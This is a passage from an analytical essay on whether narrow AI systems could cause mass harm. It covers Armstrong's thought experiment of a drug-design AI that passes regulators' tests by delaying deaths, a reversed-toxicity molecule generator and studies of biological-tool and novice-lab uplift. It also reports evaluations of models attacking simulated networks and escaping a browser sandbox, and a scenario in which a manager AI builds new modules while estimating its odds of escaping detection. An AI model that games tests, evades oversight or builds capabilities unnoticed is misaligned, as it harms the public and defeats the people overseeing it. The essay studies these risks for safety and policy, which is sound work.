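Armstrong imagined an AI system that could destroy humanity even though people would outperform it at almost everything. The system designs medicines, and its goal is to reduce human mortality in fifty years' time. It has data on human biology and the spread of disease but none on politics or persuasion. Few people will die in the fiftieth year if few are alive by then, so the system designs a drug that improves patients' health for the several years that regulators study it, and kills or sterilises them afterwards. It doesn't need to understand how regulators think, because its makers have specified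 the results a drug needs for approval.

Some readers objected that a system with no model of human minds cannot lie, so its operators could ask for the full plan, read about the deaths, and change the goal. Others replied that a system so ignorant of people might not be able to explain its plan either. It might produce only a design and a score for "reduced mortality", and operators who trusted the score would not realise that it was good because so many people were already dead. They could therefore miss the deaths even if the system had no ability to deceive them.

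Another objection was that Armstrong had given his narrow system some broad knowledge without saying so. The plan requires it to predict the size of the world's population decades ahead, which has little to do with designing drugs. Its makers would also have to choose a strange goal, since doctors measure mortality as deaths divided by the number of people at risk, and a company would want its own patients to live longer. One reader doubted that a narrow system could represent death, whose boundary is unclear to doctors. Armstrong thought that a crude test, such as whether the heart has stopped, would be enough for a program that designs drugs.

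These objections make the exact story unlikely, but they don't refute its central point that a harm can escape every test if it appears after the tests are over. This has happened without AI. From the 1940s, doctors gave millions of pregnant women a synthetic hormone called DES to prevent miscarriage. In 1971 researchers linked it to a rare cancer in the women's daughters, who were by then in their teens and twenties. Nobody had hidden the danger, but the cancers took that long to appear. Regulators then warned doctors to stop prescribing the drug to pregnant women. Armstrong's system would need a drug that harmed far more of its users and reached far more people before anyone noticed, and chemists, companies and doctors would have to make, sell and prescribe it for years.

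### What specialised software has done in chemistry and biology

In 2022 Fabio Urbina and colleagues at the company Collaborations Pharmaceuticals described an experiment in *Nature Machine Intelligence* that deliberately created something close to Armstrong's reversed goal, though only on a computer. Their software proposed possible medicines and marked down any that looked poisonous. To prepare for a conference on chemical and biological weapons, they made it favour toxicity instead. In less than six hours it proposed 40,000 molecules that it rated as highly toxic. Some were known nerve agents, none of which were in the training data, and many were new.

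The program was a savant in Sotos's sense. Nothing in it represented what a weapon is, just as nothing in MYCIN's rules represented death. But Urbina's team did not make any of the molecules, and the toxicity ratings were only predictions. Anyone who wanted a weapon from the list would still have had to choose a candidate, obtain tightly controlled materials, produce the substance without being poisoned or caught, and get it to the victims. Chemists discovered nerve agents in the 1930s without such software, so designing the molecules was probably never the main obstacle to chemical attacks.

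Biology has many more tools of this kind. In the 2025 *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools*, researchers at RAND and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, rated 57 of the most advanced ones for their potential misuse. They put 13 in the "Red" category of high concern and another 15 in "Amber", for case-by-case review. Several of the Red tools can help predict which mutations would let a virus escape people's immunity, predictions that vaccine makers also want.

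Most of the Red tools are probably easy to obtain. *Biological risk and the AI capability shift* (2026), a summary of findings from the International AI Safety Report, lists 61.5% of high-risk tools as fully open source, which would be eight of the 13 if both figures describe the same set. It also reports that only 3% of 375 biological tools have any safeguards. In Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026), Steph Guerra of RAND says that companies keep many of their tools and data private, and that she is more concerned about open tools from universities and research institutes. She also says that AI has not yet crossed most of the dangerous thresholds in biology.

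A Red rating describes what a tool might contribute to harm, not whether anyone has used it that way or who could. GovAI's *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools* separates tools that reduce the skill an attacker needs from those that advance the science and could make worse attacks possible. A specialised prediction program mostly does the latter. Its output is of little use to someone who can't interpret it or act on it in a laboratory, so it may make a few experts more dangerous while adding hardly anyone to Sotos's N.

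Chatbots are more likely to help beginners, but they are broad systems and so poor examples of specialised ones. Chatbots and specialised tools may also work together. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) considers the risk that a general agent could run several specialised biological tools for its user. The danger would then come from a combination of systems that covers a fairly wide range of knowledge, though still much less than all human knowledge.

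None of this has yet led to an attack by an AI system acting alone. Homeland Security News Wire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* finds no public evidence that an AI agent has started a biological weapons project, obtained materials for one or released a pathogen.

### A trial with beginners in a laboratory

Biologists have long thought that tacit knowledge is the hardest part of their work. In *Tacit Knowledge*, Olvera compares it to plumbing or surgery, which people learn by failing repeatedly beside someone experienced. Even learning to move small amounts of liquid accurately can take a student more than fifty tries. If a beginner's main obstacle is this kind of skill, a chatbot that knows all the literature won't help much.

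Written tests suggest the opposite. In a personal essay published by METR (2026), a member of the team behind the trial described below recalls that OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of virologists on questions about failed experiments in their own specialities. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which beginners did eight sets of biology tasks on a computer. Those with access to AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. The beginners with AI also outscored experts on three of the four sets for which the researchers had expert scores.

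Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether such results carry over to a real laboratory. In the summer of 2025 they recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use leading AI models and the internet and 76 to use only the internet. Over eight weeks the participants attempted tasks that together resemble the work of producing a virus. They received safety training but no instruction in the methods, and the AI companies' usual filters on dangerous biology questions were off. The staff who assessed the results did not know each participant's group.

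Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). Chance could easily produce a difference this small. The AI group did somewhat better at growing cells, with 68.8% succeeding against 55.3%, and tended to get further in tasks they didn't finish. By combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with an uncertainty range from 0.74, which would mean that AI made success less likely, to 2.62.

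So few people finished that the main result is weak evidence in either direction. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, written by the organisation that ran the trial, explains that one or two lucky people could change the comparison. Participants had to succeed at all three tasks, which kept the number of finishers low, as in the O-ring model. The team had planned for completion rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. It can rule out a very large effect from the models of mid-2025, but not a moderate one.

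Hong and colleagues also made some things easier than they would be for an attacker. Participants did not have to equip a laboratory, obtain materials or combine the separate tasks into one project. An attacker would have to do all of this without attracting attention. Other conditions made the trial harder than a real attempt. Participants could not ask a friend for help, study at home or continue after eight weeks, while a determined group could do all three.

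Much of what looked like clumsiness in these failures may have been the result of bad advice, which weakens the case for Olvera's view that practical skill is the barrier. Participants in both groups did rate YouTube as their most helpful resource, presumably because it shows what hands should do. But Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, found another cause of failure in the AI group's conversations and notebooks. One task began with a decision that participants could make entirely on a computer. The original analysis counted 56 people as having got past that stage, of whom 12 (21%) went on to succeed. The reanalysis found that only 29 of them had used an approach that could have worked, which raises the success rate to 41%.

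Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly worded questions better, so a new trial might find a larger effect. In Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, Joe Torres, one of the trial's senior authors, says that the models often gave quick, plausible but wrong answers. A beginner has little chance of spotting these. The same article reports virology test scores that suggest the beginners were holding the models back: experts averaged 22%, beginners with AI 28%, and recent models alone between 55% and 61%.

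The trial also gives some reason to doubt that practical skill will remain a strong barrier. More than half of the participants without AI learned to grow cells, which the researchers had expected to be hard without a mentor. According to a report from Harvard's Belfer Center, the need for laboratories, trained staff and equipment still hinders misuse, but less than it once did. As these barriers fall, a person needs less skill and fewer resources to cause harm with a specialised system. For now, that person still has to obtain the materials, find a workplace, do the physical work and avoid being caught.

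### Three automated systems in human roles

A specialised system may also do harm because people have given it a job that used to need human judgement. The systems in the three cases below were much simpler than modern AI, and nobody thought they understood the world.

On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system whose only task was to detect missile launches reported that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, had to decide what to tell his superiors. He knew that the system was new and that ground radar had not confirmed the launches, and he reasoned that a real first strike would involve hundreds of missiles. He reported a false alarm, though he later said he had not been certain. The satellites had mistaken sunlight reflected from high clouds for missile exhaust.

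Petrov supplied a general idea of how wars start, which the satellite system lacked, much as physicians supplied the general knowledge that MYCIN lacked. Petrov may not have prevented a war on his own, because his superiors would still have had to believe the warning and Soviet leaders would have had to order an attack. But tensions were high, weeks after Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner, and those leaders would have had only minutes to decide.

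In the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, nobody checked the trading programs' orders before they took effect, as Petrov had checked the missile warning. According to the US regulators' report, an investment company used a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on American shares, worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to keep its sales at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. Other firms' programs bought the contracts and quickly sold them on to each other, which increased the volume, so the first program sold faster. Within minutes the Dow Jones index was about 9% below its opening level, and shares in some large companies briefly traded for a cent.

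An automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange then paused trading in the contracts for five seconds. Prices stopped falling, most recovered within half an hour, and the exchanges later cancelled thousands of trades made at absurd prices. People had designed the safeguard in advance, but the crash was too fast for anyone to stop by hand. Its causes are still in dispute. A British trader, Navinder Sarao, later pleaded guilty to manipulating the same market with fake orders, and US prosecutors said he had contributed to the crash.

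Australia's Robodebt scheme went wrong much more slowly. From 2015 the government compared welfare recipients' reported earnings with their annual income in tax records. The system spread the annual figure evenly over the year's 26 fortnights and demanded money back from people who seemed to have earned more than they had reported. A woman who earned $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and lawfully claimed benefits for the other half, would seem to have earned $1,000 a fortnight while she was out of work. She then had to prove otherwise, sometimes with payslips that were years old.

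Staff had previously investigated about 20,000 such mismatches a year. The automated system sent about 20,000 notices a week. A court later found that the government had unlawfully claimed about 1.76 billion Australian dollars from some 433,000 people. A royal commission heard from the families of people who had killed themselves after receiving demands.

| | Soviet false alarm | Flash crash | Robodebt |
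|---|---|---|---|
| Human role the system took | Watching for missile launches | Choosing when to sell | Checking benefit claims |
| What it lacked | Any sense of whether an attack made sense | Any regard for price | Knowledge of when people earned their money |
| What stopped the failure | The officer on duty | An automatic pause | Legal challenges |
| Time to stop it | Minutes | Minutes | About four years |

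Of the three cases, Robodebt fits step 3 least well. Step 3 predicts that people will find a machine's weak spot and use it to stop the machine. People did find Robodebt's weak spot. Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging was probably unlawful, and tribunal members ruled against it in individual cases from 2017, but officials kept the system running until the government conceded a court case in 2019. The welfare recipients who knew the figures were wrong could not switch the system off.

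### From large harm to ten million deaths

Robodebt harmed hundreds of thousands of people, and the flash crash briefly wiped nearly a trillion dollars off the value of shares. Neither caused anywhere near ten million deaths, and it is hard to see how a worse error in either system could have. A benefits system can hurt people only by sending letters and taking money. Sotos's distinction is useful here because it focuses on what a system's output can go on to cause.

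Poisons are more dangerous, but they harm only the people they reach. The gas leak at Bhopal in India in 1984, one of the worst industrial disasters in history, killed thousands. An attacker with a perfect design for a new nerve agent would still have to make and spread enormous quantities of it. Groups with money and training have failed at much smaller attacks. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult whose members included trained scientists, tried several times in the early 1990s to kill people with biological agents, but is not known to have killed anyone that way. Its nerve-gas attack on the Tokyo underground in 1995 killed 13.

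An infectious disease is different because it spreads itself. The World Health Organization estimates that the Covid-19 pandemic led to about 14.9 million deaths in 2020 and 2021, which is a catastrophe by Sotala's measure, even though the virus has no intelligence. A specialised system that helped someone produce a worse pathogen would need no other ability, because human travel and contact would spread it. It is uncertain whether software could contribute that much. The laboratory evidence suggests that people still have to do a great deal of the work, and a pathogen that works in a laboratory may spread poorly outside it.

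A specialised system could cause a nuclear catastrophe without designing a weapon, because governments have already built nuclear weapons and keep many ready to launch. In 1983 a Soviet program that only detected missile launches raised a false alarm, and a few human decisions could have turned it into a war that killed tens of millions of people. A system skilled only at hacking might also do enormous damage by attacking computers that run power grids or hospitals, although recent attacks by AI have mostly involved general models.

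The Soviet Union also considered removing the human decisions. In the early 1980s its planners discussed a fully automatic system that would fire the country's missiles if an American attack had killed its leaders. They decided against it, and the version that entered service in 1985, called Perimeter, left the last step to a few officers in a bunker.

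## Do dangerous skills arrive separately from general ability?

The Soviet satellite system only watched for missile launches, but it could have helped to start a nuclear war. A specialised system is therefore enough for some dangerous tasks, though this doesn't mean that dangerous skills will usually come from specialised systems. Similarly, a person who could only pick locks could still rob a house, but most burglars can also drive, read and use a telephone.

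If skills such as hacking appear only in AI systems that are also good at most other things, the narrow but deadly machines in the critics' examples are possible but unlikely. But if such skills can develop on their own, a system might fail most tests of general ability and still be dangerous in one field.

### One score for many benchmarks

The main evidence that skills rise together comes from benchmark scores. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which Cunningham and colleagues used to measure AI progress, draws on 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. Combining the scores takes more than averaging them, because some benchmarks are much harder than others and few models have been tested on all of them.

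Schools face the same problem when pupils sit different exams. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes a solution borrowed from educational testing, called item response theory. Each model gets one number for its capability, C. Each benchmark gets a difficulty, D, and a slope, α. The model's expected score on the benchmark is then:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope determines how quickly scores rise around that point. The table shows two benchmarks with a difficulty of 145.4.

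| Model's capability | Expected score on WeirdML (slope 0.08) | Expected score on ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

Epoch estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together. Suppose one model scores 80% on an easy benchmark and 20% on a hard one, and a second model, tested only on the hard one, scores 60%. The first model's results link the two benchmarks, so Epoch can predict that the second model would do very well on the easy one. The calculation does not use a model's release date, maker or computing power. To fix the scale, Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, uses the same approach to forecast progress and look for sudden accelerations.

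Because each model has only one value of C, the formula predicts that a model with a higher C will do better on every benchmark. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports that these predictions match the real scores very well. The match would be poor if many models were brilliant at one thing and bad at the rest.

However, Epoch includes a model in its index only if at least four of the model's benchmark scores fall between 10% and 90%. AlphaZero couldn't qualify, because it can't answer science questions or fix programs. The index therefore shows how skills correlate among fairly general systems, and provides no evidence about whether someone could build a dangerous specialised system.

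### How closely the scores move together

Epoch AI has also compared benchmarks in pairs, measuring how closely their rankings of models agree, with 1 meaning the same order and 0 meaning no relation. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories, such as mathematics and coding. A model's rank in mathematics thus predicts its rank in coding almost as well as it predicts its rank on another mathematics test. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) found positive correlations between every pair of eight benchmarks, and compares this to the pattern that led the psychologist Charles Spearman to propose a general factor, *g*, in human intelligence.

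Part of the agreement is simply due to time. A car from 2020 is faster, safer and quieter than a car from 1920, but a car maker can still make a car quieter without making it faster. Suppose scores on two benchmarks rise with each new generation of models, and that each model also has its own strengths and weaknesses, which are unrelated on the two benchmarks. If T is the variance that comes from the shared rise over time and N is the variance from these individual differences, then:

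correlation = T ÷ (T + N)

If T is 2.7 times N, the correlation is 0.73, even though the two skills are unrelated among models of the same age. Epoch AI found the same median correlation across all pairs of benchmarks, and it warns that a spread in model ages can have this effect. METR's time horizons, for example, cover models from 2019 to 2025, and models that far apart will rank similarly on almost any test. Some of the correlations also rest on as few as five models.

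A second kind of analysis looks for patterns that remain after removing general progress. Epoch looked for the weighted mixture of benchmarks that explained the most variation between models. The best mixture gave every benchmark a positive weight and explained about half the variation. A second mixture, which explained much less, gave high scores to models that were good at working through tasks on a computer but relatively poor at vision and very hard mathematics. Epoch named it "Claudiness" because the five highest-scoring models were all versions of Claude. GPT-5 was among the five lowest.

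The second pattern is only just distinguishable from noise, but it fits what Anthropic was trying to build. Anthropic had concentrated on AI agents that write code, and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics as a result. Epoch AI uses this to distinguish two explanations for the general pattern:

- **Deep generality.** A single underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated. Developers can only raise that ability, and everything improves with it.
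- **Contingent generality.** The abilities are separate, and developers have to work on each one. They rise together because customers want models that can do many things and companies pay to improve them all.

Benchmark scores would look much the same whether generality is deep or contingent, but the risk from specialised systems would be quite different. If it is deep, nobody can build a system that excels at hacking without also making it good at mathematics. If it is contingent, somebody could build a system that excels only at hacking, and such systems are rare mainly because broad ones sell better. Weak sales wouldn't deter a government or criminal group that wanted one for its own use. Epoch considers Claudiness slight evidence for the contingent explanation, and thinks that companies' heavy spending on specialised training data may be stronger evidence.

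The twelve benchmarks with most of the weight in the general mixture cover subjects such as science, mathematics, programming and games. None of them tests hacking or laboratory work, so they don't show whether dangerous skills follow the same pattern. The best evidence on that comes from cybersecurity.

### Hacking by general models

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones". According to The Decoder, the network has about 20 machines spread over four sections. An AI agent starts inside the network without passwords. It has to find weaknesses, steal login details, move from one section to the next and reach a protected database. The whole attack takes 32 steps, and the institute estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours.

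Claude Mythos Preview, a general model from Anthropic, was the first model to complete the attack, according to the AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Within weeks, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, also a general model, completed the attack in 2 of 10 attempts. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) adds that GPT-5.5 did better than Mythos on a range of shorter hacking exercises. The institute published further results in May in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*.

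| Model | Date of results | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version | April 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 2 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | May 2026 | 6 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | May 2026 | 3 of 10 |

Ten attempts are too few to compare the two versions of Mythos precisely. If they were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large in the newer version's favour about 18% of the time. But the newer version also completed a second network, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts, and no model had completed that network before.

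General improvements in reliability may explain much of this progress. If each of the 32 steps had the same chance of success and one failure ended the attack, a model would need about 96% reliability per step to complete 30% of attacks and about 98% to complete 60%. A model that becomes slightly more reliable at all long tasks therefore becomes much better at this one, even if its developer never tries to improve its hacking.

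Hacking and general software skills have also improved at similar rates, which suggests a link. The institute estimated in February 2026 that the length of hacking task a model could complete with 80% reliability had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. It calculated from METR's data that the doubling time for software tasks in general was 4.2 months. Those rates amount to roughly a sixfold increase a year in hacking and a sevenfold increase in software. Mythos and GPT-5.5 then exceeded the hacking trend, though the institute had only six tasks of eight hours or more to test them on.

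However, hacking is an unusually favourable case for the view that skills rise together, because much of it is programming. A model that can read a large program and find the bug that makes it crash already has many of the skills needed to find a bug that lets an intruder in. Growing cells or winning an election has less in common with the work that AI companies train their models to do. The institute's network was also easier to attack than a real target, because no defenders were watching and agents weren't penalised for setting off alarms. The results therefore show only that these models can attack weakly protected networks they have already entered.

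OpenAI has since made stronger claims about a later model, Astra. On 7 August 2026, it reported large gains by Astra in both programming and cybersecurity in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). On 1 September, it announced that Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level of its own risk framework. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model reaches that level if it can either find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and develop ways to exploit them without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets from only a general goal.

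Astra got a perfect score on a benchmark for turning known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI suspected that some answers had been in its training data, so it made a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. During that test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In trials led by human experts, it also broke out of a well-protected browser and took full control of a well-protected operating system. These are OpenAI's own results, judged by its own definition of "Critical". Two days after the announcement, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) described Astra as the most capable model the company had ever broadly deployed, so its most dangerous model for hacking was also its best general model.

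Astra still has gaps, as all current models do, but its hacking can still do harm. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing, with equally uneven abilities, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In cybersecurity, then, the dangerous skill came from broad systems rather than ones that could only hack, but it came long before those systems could do everything people do.

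### Biological models that cannot read

In biology, some of the relevant skill comes from systems with no general ability. Evo 2, which the Arc Institute in California released in 2025, learned to predict the next letter in a genome from about nine trillion letters of DNA, much as a language model learns from text. It can estimate whether a mutation is likely to be harmful and propose new sequences, but it can't explain its proposals, answer a question in English or draft a lease. Scientists have used models from the same family to design complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and some of those viruses worked in the laboratory.

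Such models show that expert performance in at least part of biology does not require a general factor. A language model's score in mathematics or coding would not have helped predict what Evo 2 could do. The biological tools that RAND rated for potential misuse belong to the same broad group as Evo 2.

Evo 2's training data excluded the genomes of viruses that infect people, animals and plants, so that the model would be bad at predicting or designing them. Researchers have tried the same approach with language models, where it is a good test of whether a dangerous skill has to come with general ability.

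### Training a model to be ignorant

AI companies usually deal with dangerous knowledge by training a finished model to refuse certain requests. The knowledge stays in the model, so a clever prompt or some extra training can bring it out again. Filtering the training data is meant to prevent the model from learning it in the first place.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several language models of the same design from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens of text. For some models, they filtered the text first, flagging any document that contained at least two terms from a list drawn from 24,453 biology documents. A small classifier could then put harmless documents back. In the version shown below, the word list alone removed 8.4% of documents from the main training data, and the two stages together removed 5% from a smaller set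 used at the end of training. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing power.

O'Brien and colleagues measured the effect with multiple-choice questions about biology that is related to weapons but not dangerous in itself. They first removed 405 questions that other models could answer from the four options alone. They also tested general knowledge, common sense and reading.

| Test | Unfiltered model | Filtered model |
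|---|---|---|
| Biology related to weapons (guessing scores 25%) | 43.6% | 33.9% |
| General knowledge in 57 subjects (MMLU) | 45.7% | 44.7% |
| Common sense about physical objects (PIQA) | 76.6% | 76.7% |
| Everyday situations (HellaSwag) | 55.2% | 55.8% |
| Completing a passage (LAMBADA) | 51.9% | 54.1% |

Filtering cut the model's advantage over guessing on the weapons-related questions by about half, from 18.6 percentage points to 8.9. Filtered models did no better than chance on a version of the test that didn't show the options together. The general knowledge score fell by one point, and the other scores rose slightly.

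The missing knowledge was also hard to restore. O'Brien and colleagues trained the filtered models for up to 10,000 more steps on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text that had been removed, and the models still did not readily learn it. Safeguards added after training usually fail within a few hundred steps of further training. But the researchers concede that 300 million tokens is not very much, and that anyone able to run a short attack could probably run a longer one. They think good training material may be harder to get than computing power, since making the questions and documents behind their test cost more than $200,000.

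Filtering failed when the models could look things up. In one test, researchers gave the filtered models a passage containing the answer, as a search system would, and the models answered about as well as the unfiltered one. Another safeguard, which disrupts a model's internal processing of forbidden subjects, prevented this, but no combination of safeguards worked when an attacker both retrained the model and supplied the passage. The researchers note that a person who had the passage could simply read it, so the model might add little.

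These models were small and weak by current standards. The unfiltered one answered fewer than half the general-knowledge questions correctly, so the experiment doesn't show whether a much stronger model could work out the missing biology from everything else it knew. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, offer some evidence that it couldn't. They filtered medical knowledge, as a harmless substitute for something dangerous, out of the training data for models of different sizes, the largest about a hundred times the size of the smallest. They removed individual tokens instead of whole documents, which did less damage to other skills. Filtering was more effective in larger models. The largest would need about 7,000 times as much computing power to reach a given level of medical knowledge as it would without filtering.

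The results suggest that specific facts are fairly easy to separate from general ability. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works well on precise knowledge because only a small share of documents contain it. Filtering has worked poorly on general tendencies, such as rudeness or willingness to help with harmful requests, which a model can show without knowing any particular fact. Hacking is probably somewhere in between. A company could filter out descriptions of particular attacks, but hacking also depends on reading and writing code, and removing all code from the training data would leave the model of little use to programmers.

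### A general system with specialised parts

A dangerous skill and general ability could also be in separate programs that work together. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler argued that researchers had focused too much on a single machine with a mind and goals of its own. He proposed "Comprehensive AI Services", in which many systems each perform a bounded task, such as translation or engineering design, and general intelligence is a property of the whole collection. One of the services would be developing new services, so the collection could eventually cover any task people wanted done without any one system mastering every domain.

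Drexler thought this could be safer than a single powerful agent, because people could inspect the parts and have them check each other. But he didn't claim it would be safe. His list of risks includes services that help malicious people and services that help someone build a dangerous single agent.

Language models have since supported part of Drexler's picture and weakened another part. Firms do sell AI as services, but the same model often translates, writes code and answers medical questions, probably because of cost. Suppose training a separate system for each task costs $100 million, while a general model costs $10 billion plus $1 million for each task it is adapted to. Separate systems are cheaper for up to about 100 tasks, but for 1,000 tasks they would cost $100 billion and the general model only $11 billion. Once a company has paid for the general model, adding another task is very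 cheap, even if the task is dangerous. Four years after his report, Drexler wrote that language models had weakened his argument that putting many functions into a single system would be too complex.

*The bullseye framework*, by a physicist who publishes as titotal, uses the term "modular AI" for its version of the idea, the manager program that passes requests to specialists. Its example is chess. The early ChatGPT often suggested illegal moves, but a chess engine can't, because its programmers built the rules into it. A general model could perhaps learn to play as well as the engine, but there would be little reason to train it to when a cheap engine already exists.

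titotal argues that such a structure could hamper a system that turned against people. Dividing the work also divides the computing power, so each part may be less capable than a single large system would be. Most parts would know almost nothing outside their own field. A module that was superb at calculating orbits might be surrounded by hundreds of others that lacked the fact that the Earth goes round the Sun. Even a malevolent chess engine could only output chess moves.

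This argument is good if one of the specialists goes wrong, but much weaker if the manager does, since the manager can use every module without any of them understanding the plan. Their ignorance may even help the manager. A module that designs molecules but has no information about their purpose can't refuse to design a poison, just as most workers at Oak Ridge couldn't object to a bomb they didn't know about. titotal considers a manager of limited intelligence that goes on a rampage with excellent tools. He expects it to do damage but to lack the general skill to overcome people's countermeasures.

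He also raises a more serious worry, that companies will be tempted to let the manager change its modules and build new ones. This would give control of Drexler's service of developing new services to the part of the system best placed to misuse it. The manager would then lack a skill only until it built the module for it. Suppose an attack needs two missing modules, each takes a month to build, and people have a 20% chance of noticing the work each month. If the manager builds them one after the other, its chance of finishing undetected is 0.8², or 64%. If ten modules are missing, the chance falls to 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. If it can build all ten at the same time, it finishes in one month and the chance is 80%.

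titotal's claim therefore holds only under certain conditions. Ignorant modules protect people if the manager can't build better ones, or if building them takes long enough for somebody to notice. Current systems make the first condition doubtful, since general models already do a good deal of the work of developing AI. The modules in today's systems are often not ignorant either. When an AI agent divides a project among several others, these are often copies of the same general model with different instructions, and each copy has the full range of the model's knowledge.

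A modular system could also get around filtering. A language model trained without dangerous biology could still send questions to a biological model and use the answers, much as the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* used passages given in their prompts. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company that keeps control of its model could leave sensitive knowledge out of it and put that knowledge in a separate database open only to trusted users. This protection would fail if a user could connect the model to another source of the same information.

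## Should safety rules target general systems or specialised ones?

A company that keeps dangerous biology out of its general model can't control the specialised biological model that a user connects to it. How much a government should worry about the specialised model depends on how broad a system must be to be dangerous. If step 1 is right and only a very broad system could take over, limits on general systems would be enough. But if one or two skills could help to kill millions of people, those limits would miss some of the most dangerous software. Two proposals published in March 2025 take opposite approaches to the problem.

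### Limiting general systems

Anthony Aguirre is a physicist who runs the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk. In his personal essay *Keep the Future Human* (2025), he argues that the worst danger comes from systems that combine three properties.

| Property | What a system needs to be able to do | Has it | Lacks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Carry out long tasks or complex actions without much human oversight | Self-driving cars | GPT-4 |
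| Generality | Do many kinds of task, including some it was not trained for, and learn new ones | GPT-4 | AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins |
| Intelligence | Match human experts at the tasks it does best | AlphaFold | GPT-4 |

He thinks people can manage a system with one of these properties, and probably one with two if they work hard. A system with all three could replace people outright. His "full" AGI would do essentially every cognitive task at least as well as the best human experts, which no single person can do. This is close to the coverage in step 1, except that it leaves out physical work. He wants strict controls well before a system gets that far.

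Aguirre would prohibit superintelligence by limiting computing power. No model could use more than 10²⁷ arithmetic operations in training, about 50 times his figure for GPT-4, or run at more than 10²⁰ operations a second. Below those limits, the developers of a system with all three properties would have to pay for any harm it caused, even if they had not been careless. Ordinary liability would apply instead if they showed that the system was weak, narrow, passive, small or reliably controllable. Licensing would depend on how many of the properties a system had. Developers could freely train a system with one, would have to register a system with two, and would need advance approval for a system with all three.

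He would allow what he calls "Tool AI" and wants governments to fund it. This includes specialised systems, general systems that only answer questions, and combinations of the two that people can inspect. He argues that the world already has nuclear physicists, and that giving them better tools would serve it well enough without an artificial physicist. He still expects tools to displace a great many workers over years, so his limits do much more to prevent a loss of control than unemployment.

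The limits would miss small, specialised systems like AlphaFold. By Aguirre's figures, AlphaFold took about a hundred-thousandth of GPT-4's computing power to train, some five million times less than his cap. A program of that size that designed viruses would have only one of the three properties, so its developer could train it without telling anyone. In a footnote, Aguirre says that an expert virology system should probably face stricter rules even if it is narrow and passive. He would also restrict the public release of powerful tools, much as governments restrict details of nuclear weapons. These exceptions would help, but they require somebody to judge what a particular system can do in a particular field.

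The cap would also weaken over time. Aguirre cites a study of image recognition in which the computing needed for a given result fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. If the same rate held for the most advanced models, five years from now 10²⁵ operations would achieve what takes 10²⁷ today (2.5⁵ ≈ 98). He accepts that governments might have to lower the cap or replace it with rules based on risk or ability.

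### The call to prohibit superintelligence

In October 2025 Aguirre's organisation, the Future of Life Institute, published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. The signatories included Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump, according to Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). The institute also lists researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta among the signatories. The prohibition would last until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support.

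In the institute's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, Hardin (2026) defines superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. The word "most" allows for gaps, so a system that couldn't write poetry might still qualify, but one that outperformed every virologist and could do nothing else would not. Hardin also calls for more controllable tools that solve specific problems in fields such as health and energy, and reports a poll in which 64% of Americans said nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. The institute commissioned the poll while campaigning for the prohibition, and few respondents are likely to have thought about specialised systems.

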